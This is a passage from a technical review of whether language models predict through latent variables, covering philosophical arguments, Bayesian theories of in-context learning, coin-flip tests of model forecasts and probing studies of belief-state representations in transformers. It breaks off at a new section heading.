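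## The argument that language models predict through latent variables

Some critics think language models don't predict through latent variables of this kind. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, argued that the text a language model produces has no basis in "any model of the world" or of the reader's state of mind. People who talk to each other share common ground, intend to communicate something, and keep track of what the other person knows. Pretraining gives a language model only the words that result. Bender and colleagues concluded that the model is a "stochastic parrot" that strings words together according to how they tend to combine, without reference to their meaning. They also cited experiments in which researchers removed accidental cues from tests of language understanding and found that models had relied on them.

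The computer scientist Murray Shanahan made a narrower claim in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). He argued that a language model has no knowledge in the full sense, because underneath it only predicts sequences. He distinguished knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" from knowing where Burundi is. Shanahan accepted that a model can store information, as an encyclopedia does. He also considered whether training might produce internal mechanisms that deserve to be called knowledge or belief, but argued that no such mechanism could by itself be sensitive to truth, since a language model cannot check its words against the world.

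### Tracking the truth in order to predict

Levinstein and Herrmann reply that the sceptics confuse a system's goal with its method. An investor may care only about profit, but she has beliefs about companies because she needs them to make money. Similarly, tracking what is true might be a good way to predict tokens. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) adds the example of evolution, which selects for reproduction but produced humans who track the truth about at least some things.

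This is a good answer to the claim that a system that only predicts words can't have a model of the world. It doesn't directly answer Shanahan's point about access, but that point is also too strong. If Burundi lay north of Rwanda, people would have written different sentences, and training on those sentences would have produced a different network. A trained network can't detect on its own that the world has since changed.

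In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan explains that he was asking when the word "belief" is appropriate, and never meant to say what language models are or aren't. He thinks the word becomes more appropriate as developers connect models to images, web pages, programming tools and robot bodies. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), which he co-wrote, describes current models as "surely more than" stochastic parrots. His disagreement with Levinstein and Herrmann is therefore mostly about beliefs, and he could accept that a language model uses latent variables.

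### From useful to learned

Levinstein and Herrmann's case for latent variables takes up only a footnote, which mentions how common they are in statistics and how much computation they can save. Written out in full, the argument would be something like this:

1. Latent variables help to predict text.
2. Training rewards accurate prediction by a network of limited capacity.
3. Training tends to find whatever helps.
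4. So a trained language model probably predicts through latent variables.

Although latent variables help with prediction, the conclusion that language models use them could still be trivial. We can describe any predictor as using a latent variable, even if that variable is just the complete text, chosen in advance. Such a description is informative only if it is much simpler than the network and lets us correctly predict what the network will do with prompts that nobody has tried.

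Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 37 tokens per parameter. That is far more text than the network has the capacity to memorise word for word, so it has to exploit regularities. But limited capacity also favours shortcuts. Shanahan gives the example of a model that describes pictures and produces the word "dog" because it has detected a kennel. Some latent variables also take too much computation to infer, such as the two primes that were multiplied to give a large number.

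Levinstein and Herrmann acknowledge that selection doesn't always favour accurate beliefs, or any beliefs. Suppose one rustle in 20 is a predator, running away uses 1 unit of an animal's energy, and failing to run from a predator is as bad as losing 100 units. An animal that always runs uses 1 unit per rustle. If it could tell predators from the wind, it would use only 0.05 units on average. But if the extra brain tissue used more than 0.95 units per rustle, the animal would do better to run every time and form no belief about what is in the grass.

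Training doesn't reward language models for distorting their forecasts, because the standard training penalty is lowest on average when the forecast equals the true probability. But a network's capacity is limited, as a brain's is, so using some of it to represent a latent variable has to improve forecasts enough to justify the use. Many facts hardly affect the next word. After "the match ended and the crowd left the", for example, "stadium" is likely whoever won. Training also rewards predicting what people write, so if most writers share a mistake, the best forecast repeats it.

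The weakest premise is that training finds whatever improves prediction. Training changes the network's parameters in small steps that each slightly improve its predictions, and nothing guarantees that these steps lead to the best method the network could implement. The argument therefore gives a reason to look for latent variables in language models, but it doesn't show that the models have them. Levinstein and Herrmann themselves say that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

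### What would count as evidence

"Language models predict through latent variables" could mean any of three things. The *behavioural claim* is that a model predicts as if it had inferred a latent variable. The *encoding claim* is that its activations contain that variable. The *use claim* is that the model uses the variable in its activations to make its predictions. The table applies each claim to a model that has read a record of 7 heads in 10 flips.

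| Claim | What it means for the coin | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | The forecast of heads is about 0.667, and forecasts for other records also match Laplace's rule | Compare the model's forecasts with the ideal ones |
| Encoding | The activations contain an estimate of the bias | Train a probe to recover the estimate, then try it on new sequences |
| Use | The forecast depends on that estimate | Edit the estimate to what it would be after 3 heads in 10, and see whether the forecast falls to about 0.333 |

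A *probe* is a small model trained to estimate a quantity from a network's activations. It may succeed even if the network never calculates that quantity. If the activations record the coin flips, a powerful enough probe could count the heads itself. Researchers therefore often prefer simple probes, such as a weighted sum of the activations.

To test the use claim, researchers need an *intervention*, a change to the activations made to see whether the output changes as expected. The forecast should move to the value that the edited estimate implies. A worse forecast isn't enough, since almost any damage to a network would make its forecasts worse.

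Levinstein and Herrmann's analogy with the investor suggests the use claim, because her beliefs guide her decisions. Their stated conclusion is weaker, that it would be "fairly surprising" if there were no useful way to think of language models as using latent variables. There might be such a way even if only the behavioural claim were true of a model. They cite two mathematical theories as preliminary work on which variables these might be, and both theories are about behaviour.

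### Inferring a concept from a prompt

The earlier theory is a proposed explanation of *in-context learning*, in which a language model adapts to examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) give the example of a prompt that contains the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigns the highest probability to "Polish" as the next word, although "a physicist" would also be true.

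Xie and colleagues suppose that each training document has a hidden *concept*, such as the usual format of a short biography. The concept determines the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, which then generates the words. To predict a document well, a language model has to work out its concept, and it can do the same with a prompt:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

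This is the formula for the next flip of a coin, with the concept in place of the bias. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of document. In the first kind, the word after "was" is a nationality with probability 0.8 and an occupation with probability 0.2. In the second kind, these probabilities are reversed. With no examples, the probability of a nationality is 0.5. After one example with a nationality it is 0.68, and after two it is 0.76. With more such examples, it approaches 0.8 as the posterior concentrates on the first kind of document.

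Prompts don't look like training documents. A biography that has just given Einstein's nationality would normally go on to his occupation, not to Gandhi's nationality. The joins between examples in a prompt are therefore misleading evidence about the concept. Xie and colleagues prove that the model's top choice still converges to the best answer as examples are added, provided that the evidence within each example outweighs the distortion at the joins. If each example multiplies the odds of the right concept against a rival by 4, and each join halves them, the odds double with each example and grow about a thousandfold over ten. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence. A rival concept that is too similar to rule out does little harm, because it makes similar predictions.

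The proof assumes that the prompt's concept is one of those behind the training documents, that the separator between examples doesn't strongly favour the wrong concept, and that under the right concept any hidden state can follow any other. Most importantly, it assumes that the language model has learned the probabilities of the training documents exactly. The theorem is therefore about the documents, and it would apply equally to a lookup table with the same probabilities. It supports the behavioural claim but doesn't show whether a network's activations contain a concept.

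Xie and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data. They generated 1,000 documents from five concepts, about 10 million tokens, and trained small networks on them. They gave the networks prompts with up to 64 examples. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts. It didn't rise for networks trained on documents from only one concept or on random transitions. In-context learning also failed when the prompts came from five new concepts.

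Networks that predict ordinary documents about equally well can differ greatly in how well they infer the concept behind an unusual prompt, which bears on whether training finds whatever helps prediction. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a 12-layer transformer had a penalty of 1.33 on new documents and answered 81% of the longest prompts correctly. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time, had a slightly worse penalty of 1.35 but answered 96% correctly.

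Accuracy also depended on the order of the examples. Xie and colleagues tested sets of four examples in all 24 possible orders, and accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percentage points within a set. This is consistent with the Bayesian account, because a forecaster who treats the whole prompt as one document from a hidden Markov model should pay some attention to order. But such a forecaster hasn't recognised that the examples are independent.

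### Hidden intentions

In *A Latent Space Theory for Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Jiang (2023) drops the hidden Markov model and assumes only that each message expresses an intention θ. A message x is *ε-ambiguous* if a reader who knew all the relevant probabilities could identify its intention with probability at least 1 − ε. Jiang considers computer code to have an ε of 0 because even a program with bugs performs one definite computation. Ordinary language is always somewhat ambiguous, but Jiang argues that ε must usually be small or people couldn't communicate.

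If a language model has learned the true probabilities of text, its forecast for any reply y is close to that of someone who knows the intention:

|p(y | x) − p(y | x, θ)| ≤ ε

If a prompt's intention is 95% clear, for example, the two forecasts differ by at most 0.05, because the wrong intentions have a total weight of only 0.05 in the average. Jiang uses the same framework to explain why writing out its reasoning helps a model. Training text may rarely jump from a question straight to a distant conclusion, but the small steps between them are common.

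Jiang also states that ambiguities multiply, so that two independent messages with the same intention and an ε of 0.1 each have a combined ε of 0.01. With two equally likely intentions, however, Bayes' rule gives 0.01/(0.01 + 0.81), or about 0.012. The discrepancy is larger for vague messages. If two messages each leave the intentions equally likely, they provide no evidence, so the combined ambiguity is still 0.5, but multiplying gives 0.25. Jiang's conclusion that errors shrink exponentially as a prompt gains examples therefore holds only if the examples favour the right intention.

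Jiang's experiment used an artificial language with six intentions, each mostly using its own three letters out of 18. A small transformer learned to match the language's probabilities closely. When the language was ambiguous, adding messages with the same intention brought the transformer's predictions closer to those of someone who knew that intention.

The theory assumes unlimited training text and a large enough network, and Jiang says that it doesn't apply to small models. Lin and colleagues' theorems imply that for some languages, a large enough network would be impractically large. Jiang's results, like those of Xie and colleagues, depend only on the probabilities that the model has learned, so they would hold for any predictor with those probabilities.

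### What later theory has kept

Both theories date from the early years of research on in-context learning, and later work has relaxed many of their assumptions. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes an error bound that doesn't need Xie and colleagues' restrictive assumptions. The bound is log(N)/τ, where N is the number of possible sources and τ is the length of the context. A bound like this follows from a simple argument. If N concepts are equally likely, averaging over them gives any text at least 1/N of the probability that the right concept gives it. Not knowing the concept therefore adds at most log N to the total log loss, however long the text is. For a million concepts this is about 20 bits, or 0.02 bits per token over 1,000 tokens.

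Theorists have kept the basic formula. *The Bayesian Reflex* (2026) uses it almost unchanged, but proposes calculating exact Bayesian forecasts for small problems and comparing them with a transformer's. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) also keeps the Bayesian account, and seeks to bound the gap between the trained network and the ideal forecaster. Both papers use exact agreement, which Xie and Jiang assumed, as a standard for measuring networks.

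Later work also changes the prior. Xie and colleagues' forecaster considers only concepts from the training documents, which is consistent with their networks' failure on new concepts. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes transformers as combining two Bayesian strategies. One has a prior limited to the tasks seen in training, while the other has a prior over the whole family those tasks came from, so it can handle new tasks. Which one dominates depends on how well each strategy predicts the training data and how complex the strategy is. This qualifies the premise that training finds whatever helps, because a simpler strategy can dominate even if another would predict better.

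### When a latent variable is a representation or a belief

In 2023, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria for saying that a variable found in a network's activations represents a property. The activations must carry *information* about the property, the network must *use* that information for its task, and it must be possible for the activations to *misrepresent* the property.

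Herrmann and Levinstein use grammar to illustrate how a network can use its activations to make predictions. After "People", a language model should predict "are" rather than "is". If researchers edit the activations for "People" from plural to singular and "is" becomes more likely, the network was using those activations to predict the verb. A network can also misrepresent its input. Given "The key to the cabinets", it might mark the subject as plural because of "cabinets" and wrongly predict "are".

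Philosophers disagree about whether misrepresentation belongs on the list. Harding includes it because representation is supposed to explain why a system succeeds, and misrepresentation why it fails. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves misrepresentation out, objecting that neither explains anything on its own. *Use and usability* (2026) argues that information alone cannot be wrong, and that error becomes possible only when we specify a task or a format that other parts of the system can read. If that format is a weighted sum, for example, the errors of the best weighted sum could count as misrepresentations.

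A belief has to meet higher standards. Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal marker of whether a claim is true, and propose four requirements, each of which a network can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: the marker is mostly right about settled matters that the model should know from its training.
- *Coherence*: it gives consistent answers for a claim, its negation and its paraphrases, and it also works for combinations of claims.
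- *Uniformity*: researchers can read it in the same way whether the subject is cities or numbers.
- *Use*: the model relies on it when deciding what to output.

To test whether a model uses such a marker, they imagine asking it to choose an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to take out into the rain. If researchers change the marker for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, the model might choose the newspaper instead. They don't list misrepresentation as a separate requirement, because a marker that can label claims true or false can also label them wrongly. None of the requirements is enough by itself. For instance, a marker for "most people believe this" could be accurate on every settled question without being a marker for truth.

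Levinstein and Herrmann also concede that a latent variable might not be *truth-apt*, or capable of being true or false. "Burundi is south of Rwanda" is truth-apt, but "Shut the door" is not. A network might contain a number that combines how formal a text is, how old it is and how much law it contains. If this number makes "residence" more likely than "house", it is a useful latent variable, and an intervention could show that the network uses it. But if a value of 0.6 doesn't stand for a particular claim, it can't be true or false.

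Even a truth-apt variable need not be a belief in Herrmann and Levinstein's sense. A network could track whether a text is in French, and sometimes be wrong, without having a general marker for true claims. Shanahan could accept that a language model uses both a variable for French and a marker for true claims, and still say that "belief" is the wrong word.

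## Tests of whether language models infer a coin's bias

Coins are a good test of the behavioural claim because we can calculate the ideal forecast exactly. Small transformers trained only on coin flips come very close to that forecast. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained one transformer on coins with biases spread evenly between 0 and 1, and another on coins with a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8. On new coins of the second kind, the second transformer should do better because it can rule out every other bias. Over 256 flips, its total log loss was 2.293 bits lower than the first one's. For ideal Bayesian forecasters with the same two priors, the difference is 2.290 bits.

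Ordinary language models have had no such practice. Their training text contains what people write about coins, which may differ from how coins land.

### Flips in the prompt

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tested open models with up to 12 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2. They gave each model 50 differently worded prompts, such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and compared the probabilities it gave to "heads" and "tails" as the continuation. Every model favoured heads, some strongly.

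Stating a bias in the prompt had little effect. *Base models*, which have only been pretrained, still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% whatever percentage the prompt stated. *Instruction-tuned* models, which developers train further to follow instructions and answer questions, did slightly better, especially when the stated chance of heads was 0% or 100%.

Listing actual flips in the prompt worked much better. As few as three flips made the forecasts much more accurate, and longer lists helped further. Even after 100 flips the forecasts didn't fully match the coin's bias, but some of that gap is unavoidable, because the share of heads in 100 flips of a coin with a bias of 0.7 typically differs from 70% by almost 5 percentage points. Model size made no clear difference. In the Pythia family, which runs from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the largest model was mostly worse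 than the smaller ones.

Gupta and colleagues studied the updating flip by flip, using sequences of 100 flips in which the bias changed from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway through. Laplace's rule treats old and new flips alike, so at the end, with about 50 heads in 100, it gives heads a probability of about 0.5. The language models adapted faster. Gupta and colleagues could imitate them by multiplying the existing counts of heads and tails by a discount factor γ (gamma) before adding each new flip. This is ordinary Bayesian updating if γ is 1, but if γ is 0.9, the total of the two counts levels off at 10 instead of growing with every flip. The table gives the best-fitting values of γ and the totals they imply, 1/(1 − γ).

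| Model | Best-fitting γ | Flips' worth of evidence retained |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.91 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| OLMoE 7B | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 0.31 | 1.4 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models update in a broadly Bayesian way and that most of their errors come from skewed priors. I think the results in the table are less favourable to the models than that. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the latest flip alone makes up 53% of the fitted forecast, so the forecast comes close to repeating that flip.

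But forgetting older flips is sometimes correct. If a dealer may have secretly swapped coins, recent flips deserve more weight, and in these sequences the bias did change. We therefore can't tell from the fit whether a model updates badly or updates sensibly on the assumption that coins can change.

### A forecast or a best guess

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. They used coins with biases of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and flipped each 100 times. As the flips accumulated, they asked each model to predict the next one in a multiple-choice question, and took the probability it gave the "heads" option as its forecast. Models can favour an option because of its position, so the researchers also asked each question with the options swapped. They compared the forecasts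 with those given by Laplace's rule.

The forecasts usually moved in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. Larger models separated the three coins more clearly, but they often went too far towards 0 or 1, while smaller models tended to stay too close to 0.5. After 75 heads in 100 flips, for example, the ideal forecast is only 76/102, or about 0.745. The smaller models' forecasts also changed visibly depending on whether the flips arrived one per message or all in one prompt, which wouldn't affect an ideal forecaster.

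The larger models' extreme forecasts may not be mistakes about the coin, because a probability for "heads" could mean several things, as Wagner and Abend (2025) point out in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*. In a base model, it estimates how often "heads" would come next in text, which can differ from how often coins land heads because people don't report everything equally often. For instance, language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention the colour of yellow bananas.

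In an instruction-tuned model, the probability may instead reflect the best guess. If a coin has a bias of 0.7 towards heads, always guessing heads is right 70% of the time, while guessing heads at random 70% of the time is right only 58% of the time. A model rewarded in training for correct guesses should therefore give "heads" a probability near 1, even if it has estimated the bias perfectly. Developers usually limit this effect by penalising the model for moving too far from its pretrained probabilities. Since Samanta and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models and asked them to predict the next flip, their results don't show whether the models were overconfident about the coin or favoured the best guess.

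One could instead ask the model to state a probability, but its answer may not agree with its next-token probabilities. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models records of 64 flips with varying shares of heads. When the share of heads rose by 10 percentage points, Llama 3.1 8B's probability of heads as the next token rose by 7.4 points, but its estimate of the number of heads in the next 100 flips rose by only 0.2 heads.

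By contrast, telling the model the coin's probability of heads changed the stated estimate but hardly affected the next token. This is probably one reason Gupta and colleagues, who looked only at next-token probabilities, found that flips outweighed a stated bias. The two measures agreed better in some larger models. In Qwen3.8 27B, a 10-point rise in the share of heads raised the stated estimate by 9.7 points.

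### Simulating the future

Forecasts from Laplace's rule have the martingale property, so on average the next forecast equals the current one. After 7 heads in 10 flips, for example:

8/12 = (2/3)(9/13) + (1/3)(8/13)

A forecaster who simulates the coming flips from their own predictions gains no information about the coin, so on average the simulation should not change their forecast for flips further ahead.

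The overconfident forecaster who squares the terms in Laplace's rule breaks this condition. After 7 heads in 10 flips, they give heads a probability of 0.8. This would rise to 0.835 after another head and fall to 0.719 after a tail. Weighted by the forecaster's own probabilities for the next flip, the average is 0.812, so they could become more confident just by imagining flips.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested language models for the property. Any Bayesian who considers the flips exchangeable will pass whatever their prior, so a skewed prior can't explain a failure. The models were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each received 50 flips of a coin with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and then repeatedly generated either 25 or 100 more. The tests checked whether the average result stayed the same as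 the simulation went on, and whether each flip predicted distant flips as well as it predicted the next one. A model failed if its score fell outside the range that would contain 95% of the scores from simulations by a Bayesian with a uniform prior.

Most models passed over 25 flips, with the main exception of GPT-4, which failed for biases of 0.3 and 0.5. Failures were more common over 100 flips. The largest GPT-3 model did better than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may be responsible. The models did worse on other tasks, even over short simulations. Every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed when the data were numbers from a normal distribution, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed when the data were written records of patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

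The longer simulations are a demanding test because each generated flip becomes part of the prompt for the next. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each flip, it has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 flips and a 63% chance within 100.

Falck and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a drug trial in which a company has results for 50 of the 100 patients. If the company uses a language model to simulate the other 50, its conclusion could depend on whether the model simulates patient 51 or patient 100 first, although the order of the patients is irrelevant.

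They say that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. This is fair if "Bayesian" means exactly Bayesian on exchangeable data. But passing the test would not have shown that a model was Bayesian. A forecaster who simply uses the observed frequency of heads also passes. After 7 heads in 10 flips, their forecast is 7/10, which equals the forecast they expect to make after the next flip, (7/10)(8/11) + (3/10)(7/11). A forecaster who gives older flips less weight passes too, whatever the discount factor γ, although their forecasts depend on the order of the flips.

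### Replies and newer tests

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models fail the exact test but argue that the practical question is how much log loss the failure adds. They gave Qwen2.5 models sequences of 256 flips, mixed a 1% share of an even-odds forecast into each model's forecasts, and compared the results with the forecasts of a Bayesian whose prior was equivalent to having seen half a head and half a tail. The 7-billion-parameter model's loss was 0.020 bits per flip higher than the Bayesian's, and the 14-billion-parameter model's was 0.011 bits higher. Forecasting a probability of 0.62 when the correct one is 0.70 adds about 0.020 bits of log loss per flip.

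Chlon and colleagues also found that the dependence on order comes from information about the position of each flip. Small transformers that did not receive this information gave the same forecast for every ordering.

This is a good reply for anyone who wants to forecast the next flip from a real record. It doesn't help the drug company, because errors that are small for one patient can accumulate over 50 simulated patients. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) addresses that problem more directly. It extends Falck and colleagues' approach and describes a way to stabilise a model's predictions so that they yield a martingale posterior.

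*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applies the martingale property to newer models' reasoning, though not about coins. It tested models including GPT-4o and Llama 4 on forecasting questions, debates about values and decisions on whether to accept academic papers. A separate language model rated how confident each answer was before and after the reasoning. A Bayesian's initial confidence should not predict which way that confidence will change, but the models tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. The stronger this tendency, the less accurate they were on questions with known answers.

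### Equal forecasts, unequal evidence

Two forecasters can agree about the next flip and still differ in how much evidence they have. Under Laplace's rule, 1 head in 2 flips and 32 heads in 64 both give a forecast of 0.5. If 16 more flips then include only 4 heads, the first forecast falls to 0.30 and the second to 0.45. Li and colleagues used this effect to measure how much weight a language model gives its existing estimate, expressed as a number of new flips. An ideal forecaster with a uniform prior gives an estimate based on 64 flips the same weight as 64 new flips, whether the prompt lists every flip or just gives the totals.

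The tests covered nine open models with 8 billion to 397 billion parameters. A list of 64 flips had as much weight as 20 to 53 new flips, depending on the model and the question, and a summary of the totals had as much weight as 9 to 151. The weights were no closer to 64 in the largest models than in the smallest. In Qwen3.5 397B, for example, the same summary had as much weight as 9 new flips when the question was about the next 100 tosses, and 25 when it was about the next toss.

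Li and colleagues also took lists and summaries that produced nearly the same estimate and added the same 16 flips after each. In five of the six models they tested this way, one estimate then changed 1.6 to 2.5 times as much as the other. The estimate from the summary changed more in four of those models, and the estimate from the list changed more in the fifth.

Written reasoning largely removed the problem. When allowed to reason first, three of the models wrote down the old counts, added the new flips and answered from the total. Both the list and the summary were then worth 58 to 67 flips. When a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong count.

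Among newer proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 weighed both the list and the summary at close to 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of a list. Their replies don't show whether the models used hidden reasoning to reach these answers. So recent models can behave much like a Bayesian with a coin, but the evidence is clearest when they count the flips in writing.

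### Would counting be enough?

Even a perfect match with the Bayesian forecasts would support only the claim about the model's behaviour, because a program with two counters can apply Laplace's rule without any variable for the bias.

Chlon and colleagues tried to rule out a simpler explanation, that the models just report the observed frequency of heads. After four flips, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's forecasts were 0.134 bits closer to the Bayesian benchmark than to the observed frequency. By 256 flips there was no measurable difference, because the two methods agree given enough data. The models were about as close to Laplace's rule as to the benchmark, as expected, since both are Bayesian forecasts with slightly different priors. The comparison is therefore evidence that the models don't just report the raw frequency, but they could still be computing their forecasts from counts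 of heads and tails.

Feder and Urbanke's transformers don't settle the question either. If every coin has a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, the ideal forecast after 7 heads in 10 flips is 0.798, not the 0.667 that Laplace's rule gives. The transformer trained on those coins must have learned something about the prior. But as with the noisy copies of a hidden bit, a program could compute the right forecast by applying a fixed formula to the number of heads minus the number of tails.

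Chlon and colleagues found some further evidence in the activations of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Linear probes recovered the number of heads and the number of flips almost perfectly, accounting for 99.98% of the variation. They recovered the frequency of heads less well, accounting for 90% in Qwen and 78% in Llama. In Qwen, the researchers also copied a small part of the activations from one prompt into another with different counts. This moved the second prompt's forecast 88% of the way towards the first's, while copying a random part of the same size had almost no effect.

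These results support the claims that the network encodes the counts and uses them. Since the counts determine the ideal forecast, they may be sufficient, and the results can be explained without a separate estimate of the bias.

It is less clear that the models keep a running tally. Li and colleagues copied activations from the end of a 64-flip list into the end of an 8-flip list. In Qwen3.8 27B, the resulting forecast still carried only as much weight as about 2 new flips, compared with 21 for the original long list. They suggest that the model recalculates its forecast from the flips in the prompt each time. This is compatible with Chlon and colleagues' intervention, because they tested the immediate forecast and not how well it would hold up against new flips.

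### From single flips to questions about the coin

A latent variable should also be useful for questions other than the next flip. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested this by *fine-tuning* GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, or training them further on a small, specialised set of texts. Each text was a short piece of Python code that used one of four imaginary coins, with names such as KLS, followed by an output that depended on a single flip. Two coins were fair, one favoured heads, and one favoured tails. The favoured side had a probability of 0.7 for half of the models and 0.8 for the other half. There were 1,500 texts per coin, in 15 formats, and none stated a probability.

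The researchers then asked questions that differed from the fine-tuning tasks, with no flips in the prompt. They asked whether a coin was fair, which coin to choose to get heads, and whether to bet 25 or 75 on a coin landing heads. GPT-4 did very well on these questions. GPT-3.5 usually did better than chance when the answer depended on which side a coin favoured, but it couldn't distinguish biased coins from fair ones.

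A harder question was whether a coin's bias was 0.7 or 0.8. Getting this right 90% of the time requires at least 122 flips, so no single text could reveal the answer. All the models favored 0.8, but those trained on 0.8 favored it more strongly. The researchers could use this difference in strength to identify the true bias for 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models.

This is better evidence for a latent variable than a good forecast of the next flip. A network could imitate the training texts by storing how often each output followed each piece of code. Some of those outputs showed whether a bet on a flip had succeeded, but no training text involved choosing how much to bet or comparing coins, so the stored frequencies alone would not be enough to answer such questions. The network had to connect what it had learned about a coin's outputs to what it had already learned about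 bets and fairness. It might have used a loose association between "KLS" and "heads" instead of a number for the bias, but if that association is stronger for a coin with a stronger bias, it is already a rough estimate of the bias.

The estimates were inaccurate. On the training tasks, the fine-tuned models gave the favoured side a probability of about 0.97 for a coin with a bias of 0.8, and about 0.82 for a bias of 0.7. Treutlein and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that earlier training on human preferences may be the cause. That would fit Wagner and Abend's distinction between forecasts and best answers.

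The experiment also differs from the others in that fine-tuning stores what the model learns in its parameters, whereas flips in a prompt affect only its activations. When Treutlein and colleagues instead put up to 200 of the training texts in GPT-3.5's prompt and did not let it reason in writing, it essentially failed the coin task.

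## Whether transformers track the hidden state of a known process

A network can predict coin flips by counting heads and tails, so coins are a poor test of whether it represents a hidden quantity. Hidden Markov models are a better test because the order of the observations matters, as in the example of the dealer who secretly swapped coins. An experimenter who designed the process can also calculate the ideal belief state exactly at every step.

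Most experiments of this kind follow the same plan. The experimenter generates sequences from the process and trains a transformer to predict the next symbol, without showing it the hidden states. The experimenter then runs new sequences through the trained network, records its activations after each symbol, and fits a linear probe, which estimates the probability of each hidden state from a weighted sum of the activations. Finally, the experimenter compares the probe's estimates with the ideal belief states on sequences not used to fit it. Good estimates support the encoding claim for that network and that process.

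### Three hidden states and a fractal

The usual test case is *Mess3*, a process with three hidden states and three symbols, A, B and C. Each state most often emits its own symbol. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2026) uses a version that stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the resulting state's symbol with probability 0.85 and each other symbol with probability 0.075. The table gives the ideal belief state after some short sequences, starting from equal probabilities for the three states.

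| Symbols seen | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| B, A | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| A, A, B | 0.540 | 0.423 | 0.037 |
| B, A, B | 0.119 | 0.860 | 0.020 |

We can draw a belief state as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Whatever the forecaster believed before, seeing an A brings the probability of state A to between 0.37 and 0.99. This shrinks the whole triangle into a smaller, distorted one near the A corner, and seeing a B or a C does the same at the other corners. After two symbols, the point must lie in one of nine smaller triangles, three inside each of the first three, and after ten symbols, in one of 59,049. Repeating this without end produces a fractal, a pattern made up of ever smaller copies of itself. Mess3 itself has only three states and does not look like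 a fractal. Simplex (2025), a research group that studies these fractals, stresses that they come from the way beliefs change, not directly from the sequences or the process.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a transformer on Mess3 and fitted a linear map from its final activations, 64 numbers per position, to the ideal belief states. The fractal appeared when they plotted the map's outputs, even when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and plotted the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states so that each set of activations had the wrong one, the map sent every point to the centre of the triangle. This rules out the possibility that a regression on so many numbers could produce any shape. The fractal became clearer as the transformer's training went on.

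Even so, the Mess3 result may show little more than that the network predicts well. In the version above, the ideal probability that the next symbol is A is 0.114 plus 0.659 times the probability of state A, and the same formula holds for B and C. The whole belief state can therefore be calculated from the forecast, as with the dealer's two coins. A network that forecasts well must have its forecast in the final layer in some form. The only surprise is that a linear probe is enough to recover the belief state, because the final layer has to produce the logarithms of the probabilities rather than the probabilities themselves.

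Longer training improves the match, but only up to a point. Farrugia-Roberts trained 16 small transformers on Mess3 for 10 million steps each, ten times as long as Shai and colleagues had. The excess loss of the forecasts and the error of the probe both fell roughly as power laws, meaning that each tenfold increase in training divided each of them by about the same factor as the last. But in a single run of 100 million steps, the probe's error eventually rose again and then seemed to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that a finite transformer can't represent the exact Bayesian beliefs, so training ends at an approximation and happens to pass closer to the exact beliefs on the way. A simple model of this idea gave a curve of the right shape but didn't match the numbers. The experiment shows that representations and forecasts improve together, but not whether better representations cause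 better forecasts.

### What a good predictor has to contain

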